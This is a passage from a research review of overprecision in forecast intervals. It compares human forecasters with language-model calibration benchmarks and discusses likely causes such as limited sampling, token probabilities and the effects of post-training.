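The weather forecasters had the best conditions for learning, and those who gave intervals had the best coverage. The finance executives waited longest for results, and an unusual year in the market may teach them little about the next one. The developers got feedback quickly, but not much of it. This suggests that people need many similar forecasts as well as quick results to learn.

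The executives' ten-year forecasts don't fit this explanation. Executives also gave 80% intervals for the average annual return over the next ten years, on which they could get almost no feedback. Ben-David and colleagues found that these intervals averaged 9.4 points wide, about three-quarters of the 12.4 points that past ten-year returns suggest. The one-year intervals were only about a third as wide as past one-year returns suggest. Executives may have a fairly fixed idea of a reasonable range, which suits ten-year averages better because good and bad years partly cancel out.

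Rewards are harder to compare because the researchers describe no payment that depended on the intervals in any of the three cases. Ordinary work may still favour narrow intervals, since a project leader who gives a wide range can look less competent than one who gives a narrow range. Jørgensen and colleagues designed one of their studies to examine whether such reactions reward overconfidence. In finance, Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers who take large risks either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more cautious managers stay in the middle. If so, companies may select executives who would give narrow intervals whatever feedback they received.

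Nobody randomly assigned these people to jobs with good or bad feedback, so selection into those jobs could explain some of the difference between the groups. The tasks could also explain some of it, because the executives had to judge one-in-ten chances, while the weather forecasters who built intervals judged only even odds. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives contacted responded to a survey, although Ben-David and colleagues found no evidence that overprecise executives were more likely to take part. A fairer test would give people in one profession the same questions and randomly choose which of them see their results.

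The evidence is also weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because many forecasts depend on the same event. The market fell by 47% in the year after the survey from the first quarter of 2008, and that return fell outside all 280 executives' intervals. Those 280 misses are closer to one observation than to 280. If all 13,346 forecasts in the original study were independent, the standard error of the coverage would be about 0.4 percentage points. Allowing for overlap between the one-year periods, Ben-David and colleagues put it at 7.8 points. The plausible range for coverage is then roughly 21% to 52%, still well below 80%.

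The weather forecasts overlap less, because each outcome arrived within a day or two and the experiments ran for months. But forecasters often predicted a high and a low on the same shift, and both could be wrong if they misjudged the same weather system. In Denver, 23% of low temperatures were above the 75% intervals, instead of the expected 12.5%, because of unusually warm nights. All 564 intervals came from five people, so they are better evidence that some forecasters can give calibrated intervals than that most do.

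## Benchmarks of the intervals that language models state

Coverage is easier to measure for a language model than for a finance executive, because researchers can ask the model a thousand unrelated questions in a day. The most useful results for recent models come from QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko released in April 2026. They asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical forecasting questions, and no model reached 90% coverage.

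An automated system wrote the questions from news articles published after the models' training data ended, with answers due between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 older articles before giving their bounds. Eight of the 11 results were:

| Model | Developer | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 76.4% |
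| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | DeepSeek | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, chance can easily move each figure by two or three points, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain. The shortfall from 90% is much too large to be due to chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals were about three-quarters of the width they needed to be, and DeepSeek v3.2's were about half the width they needed to be.

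These figures are better than those of most people in laboratory studies, whose 90% intervals typically contain the answer less than half the time. But the comparison is rough, because those people answered different questions and had no articles to search.

### How the score treats large misses

Qin and Andriushchenko also report each model's average interval score, calculated on logarithms so that only ratios matter. An interval from 100 to 200 scores 0.693, the logarithm of 2, if it contains the answer. If the answer is 400, twice the upper bound, the miss adds 20 × 0.693, for a total of about 14.6.

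GPT-5.4 averaged 7.3. Most of that score must come from misses, because width alone would produce it only if the model's upper bounds were typically about 1,500 times its lower bounds. A few enormous misses could account for much of it. A model that answers in thousands when the question asks for millions is off by a factor of 1,000, which adds 138 points to its score on that question. Twenty such mistakes in 1,000 questions would raise the average by 2.8.

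This makes differences in the score hard to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 had a relatively poor score and low coverage, and Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that its intervals were wide but still missed many answers. Narrow intervals with a few very large misses could give the same result. GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than GPT-5.4 with almost the same coverage, which could mean that its intervals were narrower or that its worst misses were smaller.

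### What raises and lowers coverage

Coverage fell as the true answer grew. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most of them when the answer was over 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with very large quantities.

Sorting questions by their answers probably exaggerates this problem. The group with the largest answers includes questions whose answers were surprisingly large, and even a calibrated forecaster would miss more of those. Sorting by the forecasts would avoid this bias. But the bias should also lower coverage for small answers, where coverage was high, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

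Coverage fell from about 86% when the models searched once to 65% when they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the drop to models searching more when a question was hard. If so, the models responded to difficulty by searching more, but didn't widen their intervals enough to allow for it.

All the models also gave relatively wider intervals when their estimates were further from the truth. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the relationship is automatic. Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the interval width and the error by the true answer, so an unexpectedly small answer makes both ratios large.

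#### Naming a confidence level

Three models gave intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% confidence levels without a search tool. Their intervals widened as the level rose, but too little to keep the gap between actual coverage and the nominal level from growing.

In another test, Qin and Andriushchenko removed the confidence level from the prompt. GPT-5.4's coverage was 68.2% when it chose its own level and 75.3% when the prompt asked for 90%. For Opus 4.6, coverage was 67.0% and 73.6%. If errors follow a bell curve, GPT-5.4's improvement is what one would expect from making every interval about 16% wider, which is about a quarter of the 65% or so needed to reach 90% coverage.

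#### Reasoning and searching for longer

Many recent models can write out more or less reasoning before they answer. Qin and Andriushchenko varied this effort for four models, which had some background information but no search tool:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
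| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | Not available | 65.0% |

More reasoning clearly helped Opus 4.5, whose interval score also improved. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, but its three results are close enough that the differences could be chance. Even at its best setting, each model fell more than ten points short of 90%.

Access to articles helped the weaker open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) most, but it did not raise every model's coverage. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% with the search tool, lower than at any effort level without it, and the same was true of Sonnet 4.5. Articles can make an estimate more accurate and still lower coverage if the model narrows its interval too much in response.

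### Older models and the requested level

Asking smaller and older models for a higher confidence level barely changed how often their intervals contained the answer. Epstein and colleagues tested three inexpensive commercial models in October 2025 on FermiEval, a set of 500 estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten. The models' 99% intervals contained the listed answer only about 65% of the time on average, and coverage was roughly the same when the prompt asked for 90%, 95% or 99.8%. Three open-weight models also gave intervals that were too narrow.

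Two of the commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The third is unclear, because Epstein and colleagues call it Grok-3-mini in the text but list a version of Grok 4 Fast in the table of scores.

Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, found the same pattern on other kinds of questions. They took questions with numerical answers from existing tests, removed the answer options from those that were multiple choice, and asked for intervals at five confidence levels. GPT-4o-mini was in both studies, and its coverage was:

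| Questions | 60% requested | 80% requested | 90% requested | 95% requested | 99% requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FermiEval | Not tested | Not tested | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| General and academic knowledge | 69% | 68% | 68% | 67% | Not tested |
| Medicine | 60% | 61% | 60% | 60% | Not tested |
| Company finances | 17% | 18% | 19% | 21% | Not tested |

On general knowledge questions, the intervals were somewhat too wide when the prompt asked for 60% and much too narrow when it asked for 95%. On medical questions, the 60% intervals look perfectly calibrated only because the model's usual coverage there happened to be 60%. A benchmark that tests only one confidence level can therefore make a model look better or worse calibrated than it is.

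People also gave intervals of roughly the same width at every confidence level in Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments. But the causes may differ, because features of the two benchmarks may explain some of the models' behaviour.

FermiEval required interval bounds to be whole-number powers of ten, so rounding could hide small changes in width but not large ones. For example, if a model's uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one power of ten, its 90% interval should span about three powers and its 99.8% interval about six. The prompt also included an instruction to keep each reply under 256 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

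Bahaj and colleagues may have given the models confusing instructions. The instructions were meant to explain that a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that the answer is below the lower bound and a 5% chance that it is above the upper bound, but the formula printed in the paper gives 55% for each. If the models received that formula, it contradicted the rest of the prompt, although the prompt also plainly stated the intended probability that the answer was between the bounds.

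Bahaj and colleagues also report that interval width had almost no correlation with the requested confidence level. This adds little, because the answers ranged from single digits to trillions, so a few gigantic intervals determine the correlation. It could be close to zero even if the model widened every interval at higher levels. The unchanging coverage is much better evidence that the model didn't adjust its intervals to the requested level.

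#### Very low coverage on financial questions

GPT-3.5-turbo, the other model that Bahaj and colleagues tested, had coverage of only 5% to 8% on questions about company finances. The questions come from a test of reasoning about financial reports, but the prompt template has a place only for the question, not for the report. A question about a change in revenue usually can't be answered if it doesn't identify the company.

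When Bahaj and colleagues added a hint containing a random range near the right answer, GPT-4o-mini's average coverage on these questions rose from 18% to as much as 50%, which is consistent with the model having lacked basic information. The low coverage still shows overprecision, because a calibrated model with so little to go on would have given an enormous range. But it is little evidence of how well the models judge uncertainty when they have the relevant facts.

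#### Asking the same model again

Averaging several people's bounds can improve coverage because some of their errors cancel. Bahaj and colleagues averaged the bounds from three GPT-4o-mini answers to each question, but average coverage on general knowledge fell from 68% to 65%. Repeated answers from one model probably share most of their mistakes.

Combining the three answers into one interval, from their lowest bound to their highest, raised coverage to 76%, as expected from a wider interval. In another test, the model was given three of its earlier intervals and generated a new one meant to improve on them. The new intervals contained the true value only 59% of the time.

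### Wrong and ambiguous answers

These coverage figures are accurate only if the benchmark's answers are right. One example that Epstein and colleagues use to introduce FermiEval asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and wrongly gives the answer as 10^13. Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres, and a US penny is 19 millimetres across, so the right number is about 4 × 10^14. A model that answered "10^14 to 10^15" would be correct, but the benchmark would count it as a miss.

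Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the coverage that a model can achieve. If 10% of the listed answers are wrong and fall outside every interval, a perfectly calibrated model's 90% intervals will contain only 81% of the listed answers. Adjusting the model to reach 90% on that benchmark would make its intervals too wide.

If the models' 99% intervals were calibrated, about a third of FermiEval's answers would have to be wrong to produce 65% coverage. One bad example is not enough to estimate the error rate, but the size of the misses suggests that small mistakes in the answers aren't the main cause of the low coverage. GPT-4o-mini's interval scores imply that when it missed, the listed answer was on average about three powers of ten beyond the nearer bound. A few extreme misses could account for most of that average, as they did for the students in Yaniv and Foster's experiment.

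QuantSightBench also appears to include questions about facts that were already settled, although Qin and Andriushchenko tried to exclude questions that only required recalling a fact. One of their three published examples asks how much money a year developed countries have agreed to provide for climate finance by 2035, and governments had agreed on $300 billion in November 2024. Another asks how many people died in an Air India crash in June 2025, when the models could search articles from as late as August. The third asks about the world's silver deficit, which is an estimate that analysts may revise.

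Questions with settled answers should raise coverage, while wrong or ambiguous reference answers lower it. The net effect is unknown, but it can't explain all of the results. Suppose every interval misses the wrong reference answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro to be perfectly calibrated, about 12% of the reference answers would have to be wrong, and DeepSeek v3.2 would then cover about 70% of the correct ones. Even if wrong answers caused all of Gemini's misses, DeepSeek would cover only 78% of the rest. Wrong or ambiguous answers also can't explain why GPT-5.4 did better on the same questions when the prompt named a confidence level.

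Gemini 3.1 Pro's ten-point shortfall is therefore less certain than DeepSeek's. Checking a random sample of a few hundred answers by hand could settle the matter.

### Tests with known probabilities

A benchmark can avoid a faulty answer key by asking about something whose true probabilities are known. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with human lifespans in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They told 11 models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked for the likely age at death and the probability that this guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age, supplied the correct probability for each guess.

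This test, called LifeEval, resembles the task of the four weather forecasters who put probabilities on fixed-width ranges around their own estimates. It doesn't show whether a model can choose bounds for a given confidence level.

The models were overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones. When the guess had to be within one year, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%.

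The models changed their confidence too little when the task became easier or harder, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Sorting questions by how many people got them wrong can produce this effect artificially, but LifeEval takes the difficulty from life tables, so the effect it found is real.

The size of the effect varied greatly among models. Michael and colleagues measured it with a coefficient that is about 1 if a model gives the same confidence no matter how hard the question is, and 0 if its confidence changes exactly as much as it should. The coefficient was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose average confidence was 80%. It averaged 0.17 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others.

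| | Average confidence | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Other models | 66.5% | 52.8% |

The reasoning models also tended to be larger or newer, so reasoning may not be the cause. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. R1's coefficient was 0.05 and V3's was 0.78. This supports the idea that training a model to reason helps, although R1's further training may have changed other things.

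LifeEval was part of a preregistered study (one with its analyses planned in advance) that also used five sets of ordinary test questions. Over the whole study, the models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting false answers, but mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension.

A model that thinks a range is 80% likely to contain the answer, when the chance is really 92%, should give a 90% interval that is too wide, but the stated intervals in the other benchmarks were too narrow. The benchmarks also tested different models on different subjects, so this contrast does not show that models judge intervals better than they produce them. Lifespans are unusually well documented, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the life tables may have been in the training data.

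#### Whole distributions

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe their beliefs as complete probability distributions. For each of 178 questions, a model chose a type of distribution, such as a bell curve, and set its centre and spread. The questions were about averages for narrowly defined groups, such as the mean weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Most of these figures are probably unpublished, so a model has to estimate them from related knowledge.

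The models' distributions were too narrow for questions about company finance and health, but too wide for questions about salaries. If a distribution is a calibrated bell curve, 80% of the true values should lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of the centre. For the best models, the distance that contained 80% of the true values was between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations. At 2.5, the distributions were about half as wide as they should have been.

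Distributions that are too wide are not necessarily better forecasts. Renda and colleagues compared each model's CRPS with that of a simple statistical estimate based on five randomly chosen records from the relevant group. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models, scored about as well as this estimate on company finance and 17% worse on health. On salaries its score was 2.4 times as bad, mainly because its estimates were inaccurate.

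Unit errors also affected this benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, misread the units so badly that its score on health was 19 times as bad as that of the five records, and Renda and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. A reader who saw only the score might mistake these errors for extreme overprecision.

Renda and colleagues estimated the true values from limited samples, so those values also have some error. This would make the models look slightly more overconfident than they are. Changing the prompt, the amount of reasoning or the way the model described its distribution had no important effect.

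### Numerical questions in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the problems with automatically generated questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which programs built on language models, called bots, predict outcomes that nobody knows yet. Its staff write the questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters also answers some of them.

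On numerical questions, the best bots have caught up with the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored 23.2 points per question worse than the professional team. In the spring 2026 tournament, the bots scored 3.5 points better, but on only 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus warns against relying on such small samples. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots were 0.26 points behind across all question types in the following tournament, which is effectively a tie.

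These scores compare bots with people, so they don't show whether the bots' intervals are wide enough. An overprecise bot could still win because its estimates are more accurate or because the professionals are overprecise too.

The way Metaculus combines forecasts may also hide overprecision in individual bots. On numerical questions, the bot team's forecast is the average of up to ten probability distributions. If two bots have narrow 90% intervals of 100 to 120 and 130 to 150, the average of their distributions has a 90% interval of about 100 to 150, because it includes the disagreement between them. The professional team gets the same benefit, so a tie between the teams doesn't imply that single bots are as good as single people. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and in the summer tournament four professionals did.

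Some of the bots' errors come from the software around the model. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, several winning developers thought the platform's template for new bots handled numerical questions poorly. One got better results by asking the model for an average and a standard deviation instead of a list of quantiles. Another lost 80 points on one question because of a units error. That loss was more than three times the average gap between bots and professionals on numerical questions a year earlier.

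## Whether the human causes are also at work in language models

People and language models may give narrow intervals for different reasons. Each explanation for people's narrow intervals can be used to make predictions about models, and some of these are easier to test on models than on people. A researcher can read the probabilities behind a model's answer, or ask it the same question a hundred times without letting it see its earlier answers. Few researchers have done this with intervals. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as choosing random numbers or rating answers to multiple-choice questions, so it can suggest a shared cause but not establish one.

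### Seeing only part of a distribution

According to the theory of naive sampling, people treat a few remembered cases as if they showed how much the whole population varies. Epstein and colleagues propose a similar explanation for models, which they call the perception tunnel. They assume that the information available to a model supports a full probability distribution for the answer, but that each query reaches only one continuous slice of it, which contains a share β of the probability. The slice's position is random, and the model sets the bounds of its interval as if the slice were the whole distribution.

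Suppose β, the share of the full distribution that the slice covers, is 0.65. On one query the slice might run from the 10% quantile of the full distribution to the 75% quantile, and on the next from the 30% quantile to the 95% quantile. A requested 90% interval will contain 90% of the slice, which is 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5% of the full distribution. In general, if the full distribution is calibrated, coverage is the nominal level multiplied by β. Coverage levels off because the bounds stay within the slice, so it can't exceed β at any requested confidence level.

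This fits GPT-4o-mini's results on FermiEval fairly well. With β at 0.65, 90%, 95% and 99% intervals should have coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4%, and the actual figures were 63%, 59% and 64%. However, these results fit equally well with the simpler idea that the model gives about the same interval whatever confidence level the prompt requests.

The simpler idea fits the results better at lower confidence levels. When Bahaj and colleagues put general knowledge questions to the same model, its 95% intervals contained the right answer 67% of the time, and its 60% intervals 69% of the time. A β of about 0.7 would explain the result for the 95% intervals, but it predicts only 42% for the 60% intervals. This counts against the slice hypothesis, though not decisively, because the prompt may have included a confusing formula.

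#### Recovering the full interval

If the hypothesis is right, repeated queries could recover the bounds that a single query misses. With β at 0.65, the slice can start anywhere between the bottom of the full distribution and its 35% quantile. The lower bound of a 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% of the slice, or 3.25% of the full distribution. Over many queries, the lower bounds will therefore be spread evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% quantiles of the full distribution. The 5% quantile of those bounds lies one-twentieth of the way up this range, at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5%, which is the correct lower bound. The same argument gives the upper bound, and it works for any β, so a researcher wouldn't need to know how big the slices are.

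Epstein and colleagues proved this result but did not test it. The proof assumes that the slices are independent and evenly spread, and that the model calculates perfectly from its slice. They planned to build intervals from many sampled answers, but dropped the idea because so much sampling would have been expensive.

Bahaj and colleagues combined three intervals from GPT-4o-mini into one, which raised coverage by eight points. Under the slice hypothesis, combining three independent intervals should raise coverage by half of 1 − β, or about 15 points if β is 0.7. By this rough check, the model's bounds varied between queries, but by less than the hypothesis predicts.

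#### Comparison with naive sampling

In the naive sampling theory, a person recalls a few cases, which can come from anywhere in the distribution, including its extremes. In the slice hypothesis, a model has access to only one slice of the distribution, but to all of that slice. Both theories predict that coverage will level off below 100%.

The range of five random draws contains the next draw 67% of the time, which is close to how often models' 99% intervals on FermiEval contain the true answer (65% on average). The similarity is only numerical, since other levels of coverage would match other numbers of draws, and there is no evidence that models set their bounds by making five draws.

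A better test would use the main prediction of naive sampling, that people are much better at evaluating intervals than at producing them. A researcher could ask a model for 90% intervals, then show it the same intervals in new conversations and ask how likely each is to contain the answer. The closest evidence is from LifeEval, in which Michael and colleagues gave models the width of each range. The models were still very overconfident about the narrowest ranges.

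The evidence for the slice hypothesis is therefore weakly suggestive, and naive sampling is untested as an explanation of models' intervals.

### Stated intervals and the probabilities behind them

People who give a 90% interval often put the chance that it is right well below 90% when asked later, which suggests that they lose some of their uncertainty when they turn it into bounds. If models have the same problem, their token probabilities should produce better intervals than the ones they write out. Epstein and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o-mini:

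| Nominal level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage from token probabilities | Score of stated intervals (lower is better) | Score from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Token probabilities gave much better coverage at every level. At 90%, however, their interval score was worse, because the penalty for wider intervals outweighed the benefit of fewer misses. At 99% their score was better, but they still missed 10% of the answers rather than the intended 1%. The token probabilities were therefore also too concentrated, so putting them into words can't be the only problem.

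The method also favours the token probabilities in some ways. The 90% intervals built from them tend to contain more than 90% of the probability, because the chosen numbers' total probability has to pass 90% and any gaps between those numbers are then filled. Epstein and colleagues also describe adjusting the probabilities with a factor fitted to 500 training questions, but they say elsewhere that the method needs no separate calibration data, so it is unclear whether the coverage figures include this adjustment. The model could also reason briefly before stating an interval, whereas the token probabilities came from the first token of an answer given without reasoning.

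#### Information in a model's internal states

Piskorz and colleagues looked for uncertainty inside a model before it had written any digits. They gave Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, a series of numbers and recorded its internal activations just before it wrote the next one. They also had the model generate 100 possible continuations, then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to predict the quantiles of those continuations from the activations alone.

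On artificial series like those in its training data, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's continuations, so information about how widely the model's answers would vary was present before the model wrote anything. Coverage fell to 82% on real datasets outside the probe's training data, and to 68% when the probe had been trained only on artificial series.

These figures measure how well the probe predicted the model's own answers, not the true next values. If those answers vary too little, even a perfect probe will give too narrow an interval. The experiment therefore shows that a distribution can be read from the activations, but not that it is better calibrated than what the model writes.

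In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found a clearer gap between models' internal information and their written answers. They asked seven small models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A simple probe of their activations picked the larger number at least 93% of the time.

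This experiment concerned the size of numbers, not uncertainty about them. Two of the models also answered badly for a superficial reason, nearly always choosing the second number regardless of the values. Fine-tuning on such comparisons raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so the models had been failing to use information that they could use after training. It is not known whether the same is true of uncertainty.

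#### When the description is better than the samples

In other tests, models describe a distribution more accurately than they sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

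That description required little more than repeating the prompt. Jang and colleagues ran a stronger test, using 100 questions from American opinion surveys for which the prompt didn't include the answer. They had GPT-4o answer as members of the public with various backgrounds, and compared the results with the real surveys. On average, 46% of the responses would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution. When the model estimated the distribution directly, the figure was 22%.

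GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities gave better coverage than its stated intervals, which suggests that stated intervals leave out some of a model's uncertainty. But this direct comparison covers only one small, older model, and GPT-4o's description of public opinion was better than its sampled answers. These results make it hard to conclude that models in general are less certain than their stated intervals imply.

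### Random variation between answers

People's intervals can miss the true value too often if they place the bounds carelessly, even when the average width is right. If models make the same random errors, repeating an identical query should give noticeably different bounds, and averaging those bounds should reduce the misses.

The closest evidence concerns best estimates rather than bounds. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate how strongly characteristics predict an outcome, such as the price of a house. The errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, differently worded prompts and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using a single answer.

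Much of this error arose because the models misread the task in the same way. Zou and Liu wanted the effect of each characteristic with the others held fixed, but the models tended to report its effect on its own. For example, bigger houses may cost more partly because they are in richer areas, so the effect of size on its own includes some of the effect of area. Asking the models again doesn't correct this mistake, and treating their answers as independent makes the mistaken estimate look more certain. Twenty independent estimates would justify a standard error less than a quarter as large as that of one estimate, but the twenty estimates here contained little more information than one.

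These correlations don't rule out the slice hypothesis. With β at 0.65 and a bell-shaped distribution, the middle of the slice moves by less than half a standard deviation in either direction. The queries would still share most of their error, and the correlation would be about 0.94, within the range Zou and Liu found.

Bahaj and colleagues found that averaging the bounds of three answers slightly lowered the intervals' coverage. This is evidence against random placement of the bounds as the main cause, but it comes from one model. No one has tested how much an interval's width varies between identical queries.

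In LifeEval, models were overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones. Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, but some models' confidence was closer to constant than to noisy. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty, and every figure it gave was a multiple of 5%. Random errors from one question to the next and a fixed habit of answering "80%" can both produce this mix of overconfidence and underconfidence, but they would need different corrections.

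### The effects of post-training and human preferences

Companies train a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually through reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example answers. Fine-tuning a model to follow requests is called instruction tuning.

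Two explanations of overconfidence differ on whether models acquire it in pretraining or post-training. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that models are prone to learn overconfidence from human writing. If so, base models should already be overconfident. Yaniv and Foster's theory that listeners prefer informative answers suggests that post-training is the cause, because people who rate a model's answers may favour the more confident ones.

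Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models. They used multiple-choice questions with four options and measured the models' confidence in every option. The averages across the six pairs were:

| Measure of confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy, base models | Same gap, post-trained models in chat format |
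|---|---|---|
| Token probability of each option | 6 points | 22 points |
| Token probability of "true" when asked if an option is correct | 10 points | 29 points |
| Verbal rating from "very low" to "very high" | 34 points | 50 points |
| Stated percentage | 39 points | 61 points |

Since three of the four options are wrong, a model that was completely confident in every option would be off by 75 points.

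Post-training made calibration worse on every measure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause of poor calibration, which is clearly right for token probabilities. But when the models gave their confidence as a percentage, almost two-thirds of the final calibration gap was already present in the base models. Giving an interval is more like giving a percentage than choosing an option, so base models may give poor intervals too. The gap in the base models is weak evidence of imitation, however, because they haven't been trained to follow instructions and their percentages may mean very little.

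#### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They showed each model the same question and answer twice, once as part of its own reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how they measured it.

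Because the answers were identical, their quality can't explain the difference. The difference resembles the human finding that people are more confident when they produce an interval than when they evaluate someone else's, but naive sampling doesn't explain it here, because the model didn't produce the answer in either case. If the effect extends to intervals, presenting a model's own interval as the user's suggestion should lower its confidence in that interval, though this hasn't been tested.

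#### Fewer distinct answers

Post-training also makes models' answers less varied. Ansari asked 15 base models and their tuned versions for a random whole number, and tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs. Tuned models chose the lowest and highest allowed numbers at most 0.1% as often as the average for the numbers in between, compared with 30% to 60% for base models.

This task involved no uncertainty, so it does not test overprecision. But if tuned models avoid extreme numbers in general, the quantiles of their repeated answers will be too close together, and intervals built from them will be too narrow. This would also undermine the plan to recover a full interval from repeated queries, because that requires some answers near the ends of the distribution.

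Jang and colleagues traced a similar change through the development of OLMo-2, an open-weight model whose developers released every stage. They measured the distance between the model's answers and several target distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after training with automatic checks of correctness. Further training on code without instruction tuning did not have this effect on another model, Qwen2.5.

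*UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce random values from a given distribution, reports more mixed results. Instruction tuning usually made the answers less varied, but it slightly improved one measure of fit and stopped some models from giving impossible values. A base model's wider spread can therefore include mistakes as well as real uncertainty.

#### Whether human raters are responsible

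Companies often train a reward model on human ratings, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and others, which found that reward models tend to favour confident answers, correct or not. A language model trained on those scores would learn to sound certain. Michael and colleagues also suggest that human feedback could increase confidence in this way, but did not test this.

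Human preferences can't fully explain the loss of variety, because the loss starts before developers train models on those preferences. OLMo-2's answers became less varied after fine-tuning on examples alone. Mistral's 7B model, whose published training did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, changed in the same way. Its average distance from the targets rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

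Grading answers as simply right or wrong may also contribute. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an analysis by Kalai and others showing that this rewards a model for guessing instead of expressing uncertainty. Suppose a model gives one diagnosis a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. It earns the most reward by always giving the first. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that such training often collapses a model's distribution onto its most likely answer.

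Neither kind of reward explains narrow intervals directly. Grading intervals only as right or wrong would encourage very wide ones. Post-training could be the cause only if models carried over habits learned from giving single answers, or if raters preferred narrow ranges, as people did in Yaniv and Foster's experiments. There is strong evidence that post-training increases confidence in single answers, but only suggestive evidence that it narrows intervals. A direct test would compare the intervals of base and tuned versions of the same models on the same questions.

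The evidence for imitation is weaker, though models do share some human habits. In LifeEval, non-reasoning models gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their confidence reports, and reasoning models did so in 61%. People also tend to round their probabilities. In Ansari's experiment, tuned models choosing a number between 1 and 10 picked 7 most often in 28 of 33 tests, and people also favour 7. But some of the human-like habits were stronger after tuning, so exposure to human writing during pretraining doesn't fully explain them.

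### Looking for ways of being wrong

Moore's theory is that people are too certain because they overlook ways they could be wrong. If the same applies to models, asking a model to list ways it could be wrong before it sets its bounds should produce wider intervals and better coverage. Michael and colleagues suggest such prompts but did not test them. The existing evidence comes from giving models more time to reason, not from telling them to look for mistakes.

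In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models for 95% intervals on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Nine of the models could reason before answering, and most did so at three levels of effort. More effort produced wider intervals relative to the estimates, but coverage did not improve significantly. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44% across all models and settings.

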